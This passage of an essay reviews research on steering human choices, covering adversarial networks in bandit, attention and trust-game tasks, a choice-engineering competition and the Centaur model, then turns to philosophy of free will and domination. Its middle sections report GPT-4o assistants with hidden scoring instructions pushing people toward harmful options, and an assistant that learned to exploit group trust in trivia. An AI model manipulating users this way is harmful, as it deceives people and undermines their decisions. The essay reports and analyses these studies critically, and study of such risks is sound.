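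The researchers also trained an adversary to steer Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the reward from each option and favours the option with the higher estimate. With this adversary, the algorithm chose the target option 73.4% of the time, but the learner model of people chose it only 58.1% of the time. With the adversary trained on people, the algorithm chose the target 55.2% of the time. Without steering, the figure would be about 50%, so each adversary lost most of its effect when used on the other kind of learner.

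The second task tested attention. In each of 350 trials, people had to press the space bar if they saw a common shape and do nothing if they saw a rare one, which appeared in a tenth of the trials. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes and received no information about how a particular person was doing. People made 9.5 errors on average when the rare shapes came at random and 11.7 when the adversary placed them. It placed more of them towards the end, when people made errors more often, but still spread them out, perhaps because a cluster would have made people more alert. The analysis excluded anyone who made 32 or more errors.

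The adversary influenced people differently in the two tasks. In the first, it gave them real but selective evidence that the target paid better, and they acted on it. In the second, nobody had a reason to press the bar at the wrong moment. The adversary waited until people's attention was likely to fail, which is closer to what the experimenter did to the digger wasp.

### One model of the investor, two aims

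The third task was a ten-round trust game in which people played the investor and the adversary played the trustee. In each round, the investor received 20 units, each worth a cent, and could pass any number of them to the trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount passed, and the trustee could then return any share of it.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained a learner model on the choices of 232 people whose trustee had returned random shares. These people generally invested more after a generous return. The researchers then trained two adversaries against this model. The first scored a point for every unit it kept. The second scored nothing until the end, when it lost a point for every unit of difference between the two players' total earnings.

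The first adversary played 209 new people. It began with large returns, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, it returned up to 75% to encourage them. The second adversary played 155 people. It also built trust with high early returns, but its later returns depended on how much the person had invested. Both succeeded. The first earned significantly more than the second or a trustee that returned random shares, and the second produced the smallest gap between the players' earnings.

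So a single model of how people respond to generosity served both aims, and only the formula for the adversary's score had changed. It is tempting to say that the first adversary exploited people and the second cooperated with them. The arithmetic of the game makes this less clear. If the investor passes *x* units and the trustee returns a share *r* of the tripled amount, then in that round

investor's earnings = 20 − *x* + 3*rx*

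trustee's earnings = 3*x*(1 − *r*)

These are equal when *r* = 2/3 − 10/(3*x*), and each player then earns 10 + *x*.

| Units passed | Share returned for equal earnings | Each player earns |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 15 |
| 10 | 1/3 | 20 |
| 20 | 1/2 | 30 |

An investor who keeps all her money ends the round with 20 units. If both players earn the same amount, she ends with more than 20 only if she passes more than 10 units, and with less if she passes fewer. The second adversary pursued equality, and its score was the same whether both players earned 15 or 30, so any benefit to the investor was a side effect. It encouraged people to invest because an investor who passes fewer than five units stays ahead even if the trustee keeps everything he receives.

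The two groups were also alike in not knowing that they were being steered. Both adversaries started generously, so an investor would have had trouble telling them apart in the first few rounds. In Strawson's terms, both managed the investor without addressing her.

The first adversary's strategy depended on secrecy. An investor who knew that it would return nothing in the last round would have kept her money in that round, and might have become cautious much sooner. Press and Dyson's extortioner, by contrast, could publish her rule and still profit. The second adversary would probably have done just as well if investors had been told it was trained to equalize the two players' earnings, because many of them would have been happy to go along with that.

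The aim therefore affects both the final payments and whether people would have had reason to accept the steering. But the aim alone doesn't turn steering into cooperation. Nobody asked the investors to agree, and they couldn't hold the second adversary to its aim. Dezfouli and colleagues could have made it exploit the next investor by retraining it with the other formula.

### A competition to steer people

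Dezfouli and colleagues got their data on two-button choices from the organisers of a competition. In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited researchers to design reward schedules for the same task, with 25 rewards on each side. They wanted to know whether mathematical models of learning (choice engineering) would steer people better than psychological rules of thumb (choice architecture).

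There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ ways to fix the schedule in advance, so a designer with a good model has many schedules to search through. Dan and Loewenstein also showed in simulations how much it matters to have the right model. They steered a Q-learning program with several schedules and measured how often it chose the target.

| Schedule | Fixed in advance | Adapts to each choice |
|---|---|---|
| Designed for Q-learning | 64% | 70% |
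| Designed for a different model of learning | 53% | 52% |
| Target's rewards first, the other side's last | 55% | – |

With the wrong model, the designer did slightly worse than with the simple rule of thumb in the last row.

More than 3,000 people took part in the competition. In *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) reported that choice engineering was the most successful approach. The winning schedule used a model called CATIE, short for "contingent average, trend, inertia and exploration". The model assumes, roughly, that people favor what was rewarded in similar situations, follow recent trends, repeat their earlier choices and sometimes try something else. According to Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the CATIE schedule did significantly better than schedules based on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

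But the margin over the best intuitive entry was small. *Behind RaCaS*, a competitor's account, describes a fixed schedule built from rules of thumb that got people to choose the target about 64% of the time, not significantly different from the winner's rate. The same team won the separate contest for schedules that adapt to each person, again with a psychological idea. Their program, RaCaS, reached 69.8%, about five percentage points more than the best fixed schedule. These results therefore favor choice engineering only slightly, and only among fixed schedules.

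*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) explains that RaCaS first rewards every second click on the target, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth. If the person tries the other side, the pattern stops and resumes only when the person has settled on the target again. Most of the other side's rewards come either when the target is also about to give one, so that a person following the pattern won't look for them, or at the very end.

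The idea came from colleagues who tested the team's earlier schedules and kept saying they had worked out the logic. RaCaS gives people a pattern they can work out, and they stick to it. Their correct predictions make them easier to lead, like a driver in the game of Chicken who can foresee the other's move.

People steered by RaCaS gained very little from their predictions. They found about 25.4 rewards on average, compared with the 25 expected from choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly between the two sides found 28, while the rest found 24.6. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues don't yet know whether people were drawn by the regularity itself, a feeling of control or a dislike of uncertainty.

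RaCaS, which follows a few written rules, did as well as the neural network from 2020, though the comparison is rough because the two programs faced different people. The result suggests that someone can steer people's choices in this task without forecasting each choice in detail, if they have one sound idea about what attracts people.

*Attractor Inversion* (George, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of how the schedules in Dezfouli's kind of experiment work. The study modelled people's choices with networks of only four units, small enough to map completely. The map shows where a person's preference would settle if the same thing kept happening. When one button repeatedly gave no reward, the preference for it normally settled at −0.24, but under an adversary's schedule it settled at +1.11. If these figures are the log-odds of choosing the button again, the probability rose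 from 44% to 75%. Going without a reward no longer put people off, as one would expect if the adversary had taught them that the target button gives rewards only occasionally.

George and colleagues conclude that the adversary changes a person's standing tendencies rather than pushing each choice separately. They find that 36% of people resisted, mostly those who had been almost indifferent at the start, and that starting tendencies predicted susceptibility with a correlation of −0.60. That correlation may overstate how well the method predicts susceptibility. If susceptibility means the size of the shift, people who start low have further to rise, and chance errors in the first measurement would make some of them seem to rise more than they did.

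One proposal is to use the same kind of model to protect users. An auditor would fit the model to a user's recorded choices and raise an alarm if the point where the user's preference settles drifts outside its normal range.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

These programs could control only rewards and timing, but an assistant that talks can also offer reasons. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to different versions of an assistant based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024. Some people were deciding on a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, and others on how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. They rated four options before and after talking with the assistant for at least ten turns. One option suited the situation best, and the other three were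 harmful in some way, such as a tracker that exceeded the budget or one that probably didn't exist.

A neutral version had instructions to serve the user's interests. A manipulative version scored 100 points for moving the person to one harmful option, 50 for another harmful option and none for the best option. A third version had the same scoring and a list of established manipulation techniques. All three were given the person's results on a short personality test.

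The two manipulative versions also had instructions to reason about the person's beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions before replying, whereas the network from 2020 used no such concepts. Like Dennett's tiger hunter, the assistants took the intentional stance towards people to work against them.

In the purchase scenarios, people switched to a harmful option about 60% of the time with either manipulative version. For the neutral version, the paper gives 36% in its summary and 28% in its results. In the emotional scenarios, the rates were about 42% with the manipulative versions and 13% with the neutral one. Giving one manipulative version a list of techniques made no significant difference. Most people found the manipulative assistants helpful, but in the purchase scenarios, 13% of those who used the version without the list and 29% of those who used the version with it mentioned signs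 of an ulterior motive without being asked.

Part of the gap between the groups came from the neutral assistant's good advice. It helped people find the best option, and they switched to it in 32% of purchases, compared with about 5% under manipulation. Because no group decided without an assistant, one can't tell how much of the gap came from harmful advice and how much from the absence of good advice. The scenarios were also hypothetical, and people may be more careful when they could lose money on a bad tracker. Still, these assistants changed many decisions without training on records of people's choices. They needed only a language model's general knowledge of people and a hidden goal in its instructions.

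Other researchers have combined conversation with a trained predictor. In *Learning to Lie*, a 2026 conference paper, an AI assistant joined three people to answer trivia questions. It learned to predict how their trust would change and used these predictions to worsen the group's decisions. It did so both with a model of trust taken from earlier research and with one learned from data.

### How well Centaur predicts people

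The learner models from 2020 each covered a single task. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) describes Centaur, a model meant to predict behaviour in any experiment that can be described in words. The researchers made it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, covering 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Dayan, who worked on the steering experiments, also worked on Centaur.

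Centaur's score is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the choices people actually made. A score of zero would mean that it had predicted every choice perfectly, as *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out. For people whose choices it hadn't seen, Centaur scored 0.44, while the models that psychologists had developed for particular experiments scored 0.56. Since *e*^(−0.44) is about 0.64, Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models.

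Centaur also did better than the original Llama on experiments outside its training data. It scored 0.51 on a familiar task with a new story, 0.42 on a game with three options instead of two, and 1.65 on logical reasoning, a kind of problem it hadn't trained on. The last score corresponds to a probability of only 19%.

An observer who has only a record of someone's choices may be unable to reach a score of zero. Suppose a person picks one of two options at random, with an 84% chance of picking the first. An observer who knows the 84% exactly will still score about 0.44, so we can't tell from the score alone whether the observer is ignorant of something or the person's behaviour is random. Nozick's Martians could calculate the state of the person's brain and would score zero.

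Some critics doubt that Centaur's predictions depend much on the task people are doing. Its input usually includes a person's earlier choices in the experiment. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* found that Centaur beat the specialised models even without any description of the task, and that it did worse than they did on some other tasks when it wasn't given the earlier choices. The shopkeeper could make the same kind of forecast by noticing that her customer usually buys what he bought yesterday. If Centaur relies on this shortcut, its success with new stories is weaker evidence than it seems, because people's habit of repeating themselves carries over from one story to another. The shortcut would be a bigger handicap in steering, which requires predicting how people will respond when their circumstances change. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur's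 predictions, not its use in steering.

Other critics say that Centaur would explain nothing even if it predicted better. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model behaves in wildly implausible ways when given absurd instructions, because it lacks the basic limits of a human mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and argues that it could fit almost any data with enough statistical regularity, even data that didn't come from people.

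Binz and colleagues found that in a set of economic games, Centaur predicted people correctly 64% of the time but an artificial player only 35% of the time. But the objection concerns what Centaur could learn if someone trained it on such players, so this result doesn't answer it.

Dennett made a similar complaint about the Martians, but their physics would give them the right answer in any circumstances. Centaur also lacks a theory of what people are doing, and it can't predict correctly in all circumstances without one.

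The model also falls far short of the Martians' ability to predict a person's whole series of 100 choices with certainty. With an average log loss of 0.44 per choice, it would give the series a probability of *e*^(−44), or about one in 10¹⁹.

With the usual prizes, Newcomb's predictor needs to be right only slightly more than half the time, though it has to forecast a single unusual choice without first watching the person make dozens like it. No steering program has come near complete control over a particular person. RaCaS could react to every click, yet people chose the non-target button 30% of the time. Still, a shop with a million customers could profit from raising the share who choose the product it promotes from 50% to 70%, even if it could barely predict what any one of them would buy next.

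## People whose decisions are foreseen by a scanner or planned by a designer

No machine can yet predict everything a person will decide, so researchers ask people to imagine one and say what they think of it. Two imaginary cases help separate prediction from planning. In the first, Jill wears a brain scanner that predicts all her decisions but can't affect them. In the second, a goddess created Ernie so that he would do one particular thing thirty years later, and nobody scans him.

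### A vote that a scanner foresees

In *Free Will* (2012), Sam Harris imagined a perfect brain scanner that would let someone else report what you were about to think and do. He thought it would expose your feeling of freedom as an illusion. In *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'* (2014), Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter tested whether other people would draw the same conclusion.

In one story, Jill agrees to wear a lightweight cap for a month. Neuroscientists use her brain activity to predict her decisions with 100% accuracy before she is aware of making them. They predict that she will vote for Smith for President and Green for Governor, and she does. Now and then she tries to trick them by changing her mind at the last second, but they predict that too.

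One experiment compared this story with another in which the scientists could also manipulate Jill's decisions. A second emphasized the physical basis of the mind more, and a third replaced the scanner with mindreaders. The results were similar each time, with most people thinking that perfect prediction did not threaten free will unless it came with manipulation. Nahmias (2015) reports in *Obama’s BRAIN and Free Will* that 80% of the students in the study thought such technology was possible and at least three-quarters said Jill had free will.

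Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, give fuller results for a survey with nearly the same story. They analysed answers from 122 students, after excluding 25 who failed checks of attention and understanding. Of the 122, 91% agreed that Jill voted for Governor of her own free will, and 90% that she was responsible for her vote. Only 12% agreed that people would lack free will if the technology existed.

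Another 166 people read that the scientists could alter Jill's brain activity without her noticing, and that they did so for one of her two votes. For that vote, 80% said she lacked free will and 74% said she wasn't responsible. The scientists left her other vote alone, but only 74% called it free, compared with 91% when the scientists had no power to interfere. Fewer people also held her responsible for the unaltered vote (83% instead of 90%), but that difference could be due to chance.

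### Whether people accepted the story

People may have called Jill free only because they didn't really believe the scanner was perfect. Rose, Buckwalter and Nichols (2017), in *Neuroscientific Prediction and the Intrusion of Intuitive Metaphysics*, gave the original wording to 102 Americans online. When the scientists only predicted Jill's vote, 94% said she chose freely, and when the scientists manipulated it, nobody said so. Another 119 people read a simpler story in which Jill pressed a button with her left hand. Of those who read that the scientists only predicted this, 97% said she chose freely.

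Rose and colleagues then looked at how the people who had called the predicted choice free answered three other questions.

| | Vote: yes | Button: yes |
|---|---|---|
| Could Jill have chosen otherwise after the predictive brain activity occurred? | 69% | 24% |
| Could she have chosen otherwise when she became aware of what she was going to do? | 81% | 51% |
| Could she have changed her mind at that point? | 84% | 62% |

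In the voting story, 60% answered yes to all three. Rose and colleagues concluded that people misread the story because they assumed a free decision stays open until the last moment.

A defender of the original study can reply that "could have chosen otherwise" has two meanings. It may mean that Jill could have chosen differently with everything up to her choice the same, which contradicts the story. Or it may mean that she would have chosen differently if she had wanted to, in which case the scientists would have seen different brain activity and predicted a different choice. To rule out this second meaning, Rose and colleagues asked another group whether someone with exactly the same brain activity as Jill could still use the other hand. On a scale from 1 to 7, agreement averaged 3.1 when the scientists altered her choice and 5.2 when they only predicted it, a figure that is hard to reconcile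 with a perfect scanner.

But the answers about the button don't fit their explanation well. Nearly everyone called Jill's choice free, yet only about a quarter of these people thought she could have used her other hand once the brain activity had occurred. The rest seem to have accepted the prediction and still called her free. Many of them also contradicted themselves. At least 38% said that Jill couldn't choose otherwise after the brain activity but could change her mind after becoming aware of her decision, even though she becomes aware of it only after the activity. Answers this inconsistent are weak evidence for any theory of what people believe about free will.

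*Natural Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Intrusive Metaphysics* (Nadelhoffer, Rose and colleagues, 2020) reports a larger test with 1,296 people. Some read an older story about a supercomputer that uses the laws of nature and the state of the world twenty years before Jeremy Hall's birth to deduce that he will rob a bank at 6 p.m. on 26 January 2195, and he does. In the original survey, which Nadelhoffer helped run, 76% said Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. Others read about a universe that someone repeatedly re-creates, always with the same outcome. Some versions replaced the robbery with a rescue, or Jeremy with a robot.

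Two-thirds of the participants thought what they had read was impossible. When the story described a particular act, half of them gave the character some chance of doing something else, although the story left none. Among those who gave the character no such chance and had read about a human, only 39% called that person free.

So most people who took the prediction at face value denied that the person was free, but the 39% may be too low. Nadelhoffer and colleagues argue from their own data that judging someone free leads people to give him a chance of acting otherwise. If so, excluding everyone who gave him a chance also excludes many who were inclined to call him free, and nobody knows how they would have answered had they accepted that he had none. Still, *Folk Intuitions and the Conditional Ability to Do Otherwise* reports a similar result, that most people judged free will incompatible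 with determinism after their attention was drawn to the two meanings of "could have done otherwise".

The surveys show clearly that people treat prediction and manipulation very differently. They leave it unclear whether most people would still call Jill free if they fully accepted that she couldn't have voted any other way. But that doubt is about determinism rather than prediction, because the causes of her vote would be the same if she took off the cap.

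### Whether a complete explanation leaves room for reasons

About a fifth of the students in Nahmias and Thompson's survey thought Jill's reasons had no effect on what she did. These students were also much more likely to doubt her freedom. They may have reasoned, as Malcolm did about the boy and the ball, that if her brain activity fully explains her vote, her reasons can't help explain it.

Dennett argued against this in *Mechanism and Responsibility*. People usually give a mechanical explanation of someone's behaviour when something has gone wrong, as with the man whose lesion stopped him saying "father". The lesion excuses him because it would have stopped him whatever he knew or wanted. In a healthy brain, the mechanism is what makes behaviour respond to reasons, so explaining the behaviour mechanically doesn't excuse it in the same way. The chess computer's circuits fully explain why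 it leaves the knight alone. But the same circuits would have taken the knight if the rook had been safe, so it is also true that the computer leaves the knight because taking it would lose a rook.

The same test works for Jill. If she had learned on the eve of the election that Green took bribes, her brain would have been in a different state, and the scientists would have predicted, correctly, that she would vote for someone else. Her reasons therefore affect her vote, even though the scientists can read them in her brain. If the scientists had fixed her vote by altering her brain, the news about Green would have made no difference.

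Nahmias and Thompson describe a 2007 survey that used stories in which earlier events completely determined what people did. Participants were more willing to call these people free and responsible when the story traced their acts to thoughts, desires and plans than when it traced them to chemical reactions and neural processes. Nahmias and Thompson suggest that people hesitate to hold someone responsible for an act if they think causes other than the person's reasons fully explain it.

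Dennett thought that progress in mechanical explanation brought a different danger. Controlling other people used to require influencing their reasoning, even if only by threats or lies. Drugs, surgery and brainwashing make it practical to bypass that reasoning. A scanner that only predicts Jill's vote doesn't interfere with her reasoning, but scientists could learn from it how to build one that does. This may partly explain why fewer people called her unaltered vote free when the scientists had the power to interfere.

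His argument does not address the worry that, even though Jill's reasons affect her vote, causes that existed before she was born may have determined those reasons. The story of Ernie develops this worry into an argument.

### Ernie and Professor Plum

The philosopher Alfred Mele tells the story of Diana, a goddess in a deterministic universe who wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She assembles a zygote, or fertilised egg, atom by atom in a woman called Mary. She deduces from the laws of nature and the state of the universe that the zygote will grow into a man, Ernie, who has excellent self-control and will bring the event about because he judges, after rational deliberation, that this is best. Thirty years later, he does so. Deery and Nahmias, in *Why the Manipulation Argument Fails*, use a version in which Ernie steals a wallet containing $100.

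The argument has two premises:

1. Ernie isn't free or responsible when he steals the wallet, because of how Diana made him.
2. Ernie doesn't differ in any way that matters from an ordinary thief in a deterministic universe.

So the ordinary thief isn't free or responsible either. According to Kearns, this argument keeps Mele from endorsing compatibilism, the view that people can be free even if determinism is true.

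Diana has the highest grade of predictive power. Much like Molina's God, she knows what each possible zygote would grow up to do and chooses which one will exist. But Ernie doesn't exist yet when she acts, so she doesn't steer him in the usual sense, by showing or offering him things, or tamper with his reasoning.

Derk Pereboom reaches the same conclusion through four cases. In each, Professor Plum kills a woman called White for his own advantage. He approves of his motive, no irresistible desire drives him, and he would have held back if he had seen a strong enough reason to.

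1. Just before Plum starts to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish, and so he decides to kill White.
2. Neuroscientists programmed Plum at the beginning of his life so that he would reason selfishly and, in these circumstances, decide to kill White.
3. Plum's family and community trained him to reason selfishly when he was too young to resist, and this training leads to the same decision.
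4. Plum had a normal upbringing in a deterministic universe, and ordinary causes lead to the same decision.

Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly doesn't deserve blame in the first case. He finds no difference between one case and the next that could make Plum deserve it, so he concludes that ordinary Plum doesn't deserve it either. He argues that the best explanation for this is that causes beyond Plum's control determine his decision in all four cases.

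Michael McKenna has pointed out that the steps can also run the other way. Someone who begins with ordinary Plum may think it far from obvious that he is blameless. If the differences between neighbouring cases don't matter, it is then far from obvious that he is blameless when neuroscientists programmed him. The steps give a reason to judge all the cases alike, but no reason to start from one end rather than the other.

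### Is Ernie as responsible as anyone?

Defenders of the hard-line reply accept that Ernie is no different from an ordinary thief and conclude that he is just as responsible. John Martin Fischer defends this reply in *Zygote Argument Remixed*. He imagines that Ernie's parents, John and Mary, conceived him in the usual way, intending that he do a particular thing thirty years later. Their intention seems to have no bearing on whether he is responsible for doing it.

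Diana's knowledge adds nothing to what goes on in Ernie, though a critic could object that she knows what will happen while parents can only hope. Suppose two universes are exactly alike from his conception onwards, except that Diana assembled the zygote in one and it formed by chance in the other. The two Ernies think the same thoughts and take the wallet for the same reason. Anyone who excuses only Diana's Ernie would have to explain how a plan that he has never heard of and that leaves no trace in his life makes him less responsible.

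The reply is less convincing when the neuroscientists press the button. Plum already had a character and a way of reasoning, and he would not have killed White if they had not pressed it. The killing reflects what they did to him that day more than the person he was. Ernie had no earlier character for Diana to override. One can therefore hold Ernie responsible and excuse Plum in this case, although this means rejecting one of the steps in Pereboom's argument.

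Even those who feel that Ernie isn't free may be wrong to blame determinism. Mickelson argues that luck in how he was made undermines his freedom, since he didn't create himself. Nobody creates themselves, so if this is the problem, it would also arise in a universe without deterministic laws. It's also possible that most people don't share the feeling. In *It was all a cruel angel's thesis from the start*, Cova concludes that ordinary people's intuitions about zygote cases don't support the zygote argument.

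### Does a plan differ from a mere cause?

On the soft-line reply, Ernie may not be responsible, but he differs from an ordinary thief. Ziegler (2017) attributes the feeling that manipulated people aren't responsible to the manipulators' deliberate plan against them. The causes behind an ordinary theft include no such plan by others. Deery and Nahmias, in *Defeating manipulation arguments*, add that determinism alone doesn't make causes outside a person explain an act better than causes within the person.

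Diana's case differs from one in which the zygote forms by chance. If she had wanted the wallet left alone, she would have made a different zygote, so the theft depends systematically on her wishes. In the chance case, some small change in the distant past might also have prevented the theft, but nobody was in a position to choose that change for this purpose.

This difference gives us a reason to blame Diana, but it is less clear that it matters for Ernie. Blaming her need not mean blaming him less, just as having an accomplice doesn't halve a burglar's guilt. Pereboom tests the point by replacing the planners with a force field that happens to have the same effect, and he finds that Plum still seems unfree. Deery and Nahmias think far fewer people would judge Plum unfree in that case. They cite experiments by Phillips and Shaw, who found that people blame a wrongdoer less if someone else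 intended that very act. So another person's purpose affects how people judge, but the case of the two Ernies is a reason to doubt that it should.

Deery and Nahmias also argue that nobody in a universe like ours could do what Diana does. Ismael argues from the speed of light that there can be no perfect predictor inside the world, and they extend this argument to planners. To plan thirty years ahead, Diana would have to account for influences from up to thirty light-years away.

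The point is correct, and it shows that a universe can be deterministic even if no planner like Diana could exist in it. But the unease doesn't seem to depend on certainty. If Diana's plans worked 99 times in 100, and her plan for Ernie was one of those that worked, anyone who excused him before would probably still excuse him. Deery and Nahmias reply that a planner who merely gets lucky doesn't control what happens, which is fair if she was guessing but much less so if she was nearly always right. Nahmias thinks the brain is too complex for a perfect scanner ever to exist, but he still learned a good deal by asking people about one.

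### Frankfurt's watcher

Diana foresees what Ernie will do and uses her power over him. In a famous example from 1969, Harry Frankfurt described a man called Black who has a similar power but never uses it. Black wants Jones to perform a certain act and is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to decide. If he saw that Jones was going to decide against it, he would make Jones do it. But Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

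Jones couldn't have avoided the act, because Black would have stopped him from deciding otherwise. Frankfurt still held that Jones is fully responsible, since Black played no part in what happened. Jones would have reasoned and acted the same way if Black had been absent.

David Widerker and Robert Kane objected to how Black predicts Jones's decision. If an earlier sign guarantees what Jones will decide, then the decision is determined in the story, and whether people can be responsible for such decisions is the point in dispute. If the sign is merely reliable, Jones might still surprise Black, so he could have decided otherwise. This is a serious problem for anyone trying to prove that responsibility doesn't require alternatives, but it doesn't affect the distinction between having control and using it, because Black left Jones alone in either case.

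Philosophers largely agree about Jones, even when they disagree about Ernie. According to Deery and Nahmias, both Pereboom and Mele hold that predicting an act in order to ensure it, without intervening, doesn't threaten free will in the way that manipulation does. The drop from 91% to 74% suggests that some survey respondents were less sure. They may have suspected the scientists of interfering with the other vote too, or felt that living at someone's mercy is itself a kind of unfreedom. The second would be a complaint about domination, and that complaint can be justified even if Jones is responsible for everything he does.

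### Prediction or another's purpose

Prediction itself causes very little of the unease. All but 9% of the students agreed that Jill's vote was free when the scientists could only foresee it, and some of that 9% probably thought her reasons had no effect. More people might object if they fully accepted that she couldn't have voted otherwise, but their objection would be to what the scanner revealed about the causes of her vote.

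The large change in people's answers comes when the scientists alter Jill's vote, but the surveys can't show how much of it is due to the scientists' purpose, because altering the vote also bypasses Jill's reasons. A stray electrical pulse that switched her vote would serve nobody's purpose, yet few people would say that she had voted freely. If the scientists had instead persuaded her with a good argument, they would have had a purpose, but most people would probably still call her vote free.

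Ernie's case comes closer to isolating the effect of a designer's purpose, because Diana never bypasses his reasons. The unease seems to come mainly from her plan, since it fades when chance assembles the same zygote. But most of that unease is about what Diana did, and it is a poor reason to think Ernie is any less of an agent.

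## The kind master and the prosecutor: when steering is domination

Frankfurt's Jones might object to living under Black's power, even though Black never uses it. Pettit has built a political theory, a modern form of Roman republicanism, on objections of this kind. Its standard example is a slave with a kind master. The master could lock him up, punish him or give him orders, but she lets him live as he likes. Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that in the Roman version the master is also gullible, so the slave can easily outwit her. The Romans still considered him unfree, because he had a master.

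In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that an agent dominates a person in a choice if the agent can interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with a different one (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. Suppose an employer could fire a worker for speaking about politics but lets everyone say what they like at election time. The worker still speaks only with the employer's permission, so the employer dominates the worker in that choice. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects basic liberties, such as speaking, moving house or managing one's own affairs, while power over a trivial choice, such as which bun to have, would hardly matter.

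Suppose a predictor knows how a woman would respond to any message, and could steer her but never does. Its forecasts don't interfere with her, because they leave her options as they were. Whether it dominates her depends on what it could send. If it could send lies or threats and nobody could stop it, it dominates her already. If it could send only the truth, the answer is less clear. Pettit also counts manipulating someone's understanding of an option as interference, and a clever selection of truths might do that. He adds that a dominator must know about its power, so a company with a perfect model of its customers doesn't dominate them if nobody there has realised what the model can do.

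### Power and probability

The political philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer think they can explain what is wrong with the slave's position without a new definition of freedom. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom*, Carter (2007) holds that people are unfree to do something only if others make it impossible. A kind master seems to make nothing impossible, but Carter measures a person's overall freedom by combinations of actions, not just single ones. Someone facing a bandit who demands "your money or your life" can keep the money or walk away, but not both.

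Each combination of actions counts in proportion to the probability that nobody would prevent it. Suppose the slave could insult his master today and go to the market tomorrow, and there is a 1% chance that she would lock him up for the insult. He can do either thing alone and has a 99% chance of being able to do both, so his score is 1 + 1 + 0.99 = 2.99. Someone without a master would score 3. The master's power therefore makes the slave less free even if she never uses it, but only in proportion to the probability that she would.

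Pettit objects that a slave can't make himself free by pleasing his master. According to *Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater 2020), Carter and Kramer can reply that a slave who has to be subservient is already less free, because he can't both defy his master and be left alone. This is a good reply, but it doesn't cover a master who would certainly never interfere, whatever the slave did. Her slave would score 3 on Carter's measure.

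The disagreement is clearer if one splits the probability of interference into two factors:

P(interference) = *w* × *s*

Let *w* be the probability that the powerful person will want to interfere, and *s* the probability that she will succeed if she does. A kind master might have a *w* of 1/1,000 and an *s* of 1. A hostile neighbour in a well-policed town might have a *w* of 1/50 and an *s* of 1/20. In both cases *w* × *s* is 1/1,000, so on Carter's view the two threaten freedom equally if they would prevent the same things. Pettit is mainly concerned with *s*, which is twenty times higher for the master. Lovett and Pettit say in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019) that protection should make non-interference as likely as possible in each scenario, "regardless of the probability of that scenario itself".

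Predicting the master therefore has a different effect from predicting the slave. If the slave could foresee that his master would always be kind, he would know that *w* was zero and have nothing to fear, but he would still be living by her permission. If the master could foresee his every response, *s* would rise, because she could pick the lie or threat that was sure to work. The product of the two factors seems the right measure of how worried to be. But *s* matters more in deciding whether someone is at another's mercy, because the steered person usually has no control over the steerer's intentions.

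Goldwater thinks both sides concede too much when they say that a kind master doesn't interfere. Slavery interferes with every slave, just as a prison wall interferes with a prisoner even when he sits still. This argument is persuasive where the law treats a person as property and sends runaways back. It is less persuasive about the predictor, who may have put no such barrier in place and may have only an unused ability to send a message.

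### Whether everyone is dominated

In *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, Simpson (2017) argues that Pettit's test makes freedom impossible. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could together overpower him, though none could do it alone. All three are benevolent, but the slave still depends on their goodwill, so by Pettit's reasoning they dominate him. Everyone who lives among other people is in a similar position. The customers in a café could gang up and throw out whoever walks in, and only their decency stops them. The police can't solve the problem, because they could gang up too. Simpson concludes that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue.

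Lovett and Pettit reply that a collection of people doesn't automatically have the powers it would have as a team. Suppose two strangers who live near a park would each like to attack a woman who jogs there, but neither could do it alone. They can't attack her together unless each knows what the other wants and they have some plan for meeting. Without these, a team might form, but none yet exists that could attack her. By contrast, if every customer in a café in a racist town knows that the others would help throw out a black visitor, the customers already have the power to do it, and they dominate him even if they let him drink his coffee.

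The reply deals with most groups of strangers, but it leaves many individuals with some power to hurt one another. Pettit accepts this and asks only for enough protection that people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. That standard is vague, and it doesn't fully answer Simpson, since laws protect people only if enough others are willing to uphold them. But it separates the kind master from the ordinary neighbour, whom the law would probably stop or punish for hurting someone.

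It also gives a sensible answer about prediction. Almost anyone could steer a person if they acquired a perfect model of that person's mind, but this doesn't mean that almost everyone dominates them. A company that has the model, knows what the model can do and faces no check on its use is in the same position as the café customers.

### The prosecutor's best investigation

The kind master has power she doesn't use. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who steers a judge in every case, although he can't lie to her or threaten her.

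The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both kinds of mistake equally, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume she convicts. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including which tests to run and which witnesses to question, and the law requires him to report the full result. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why.

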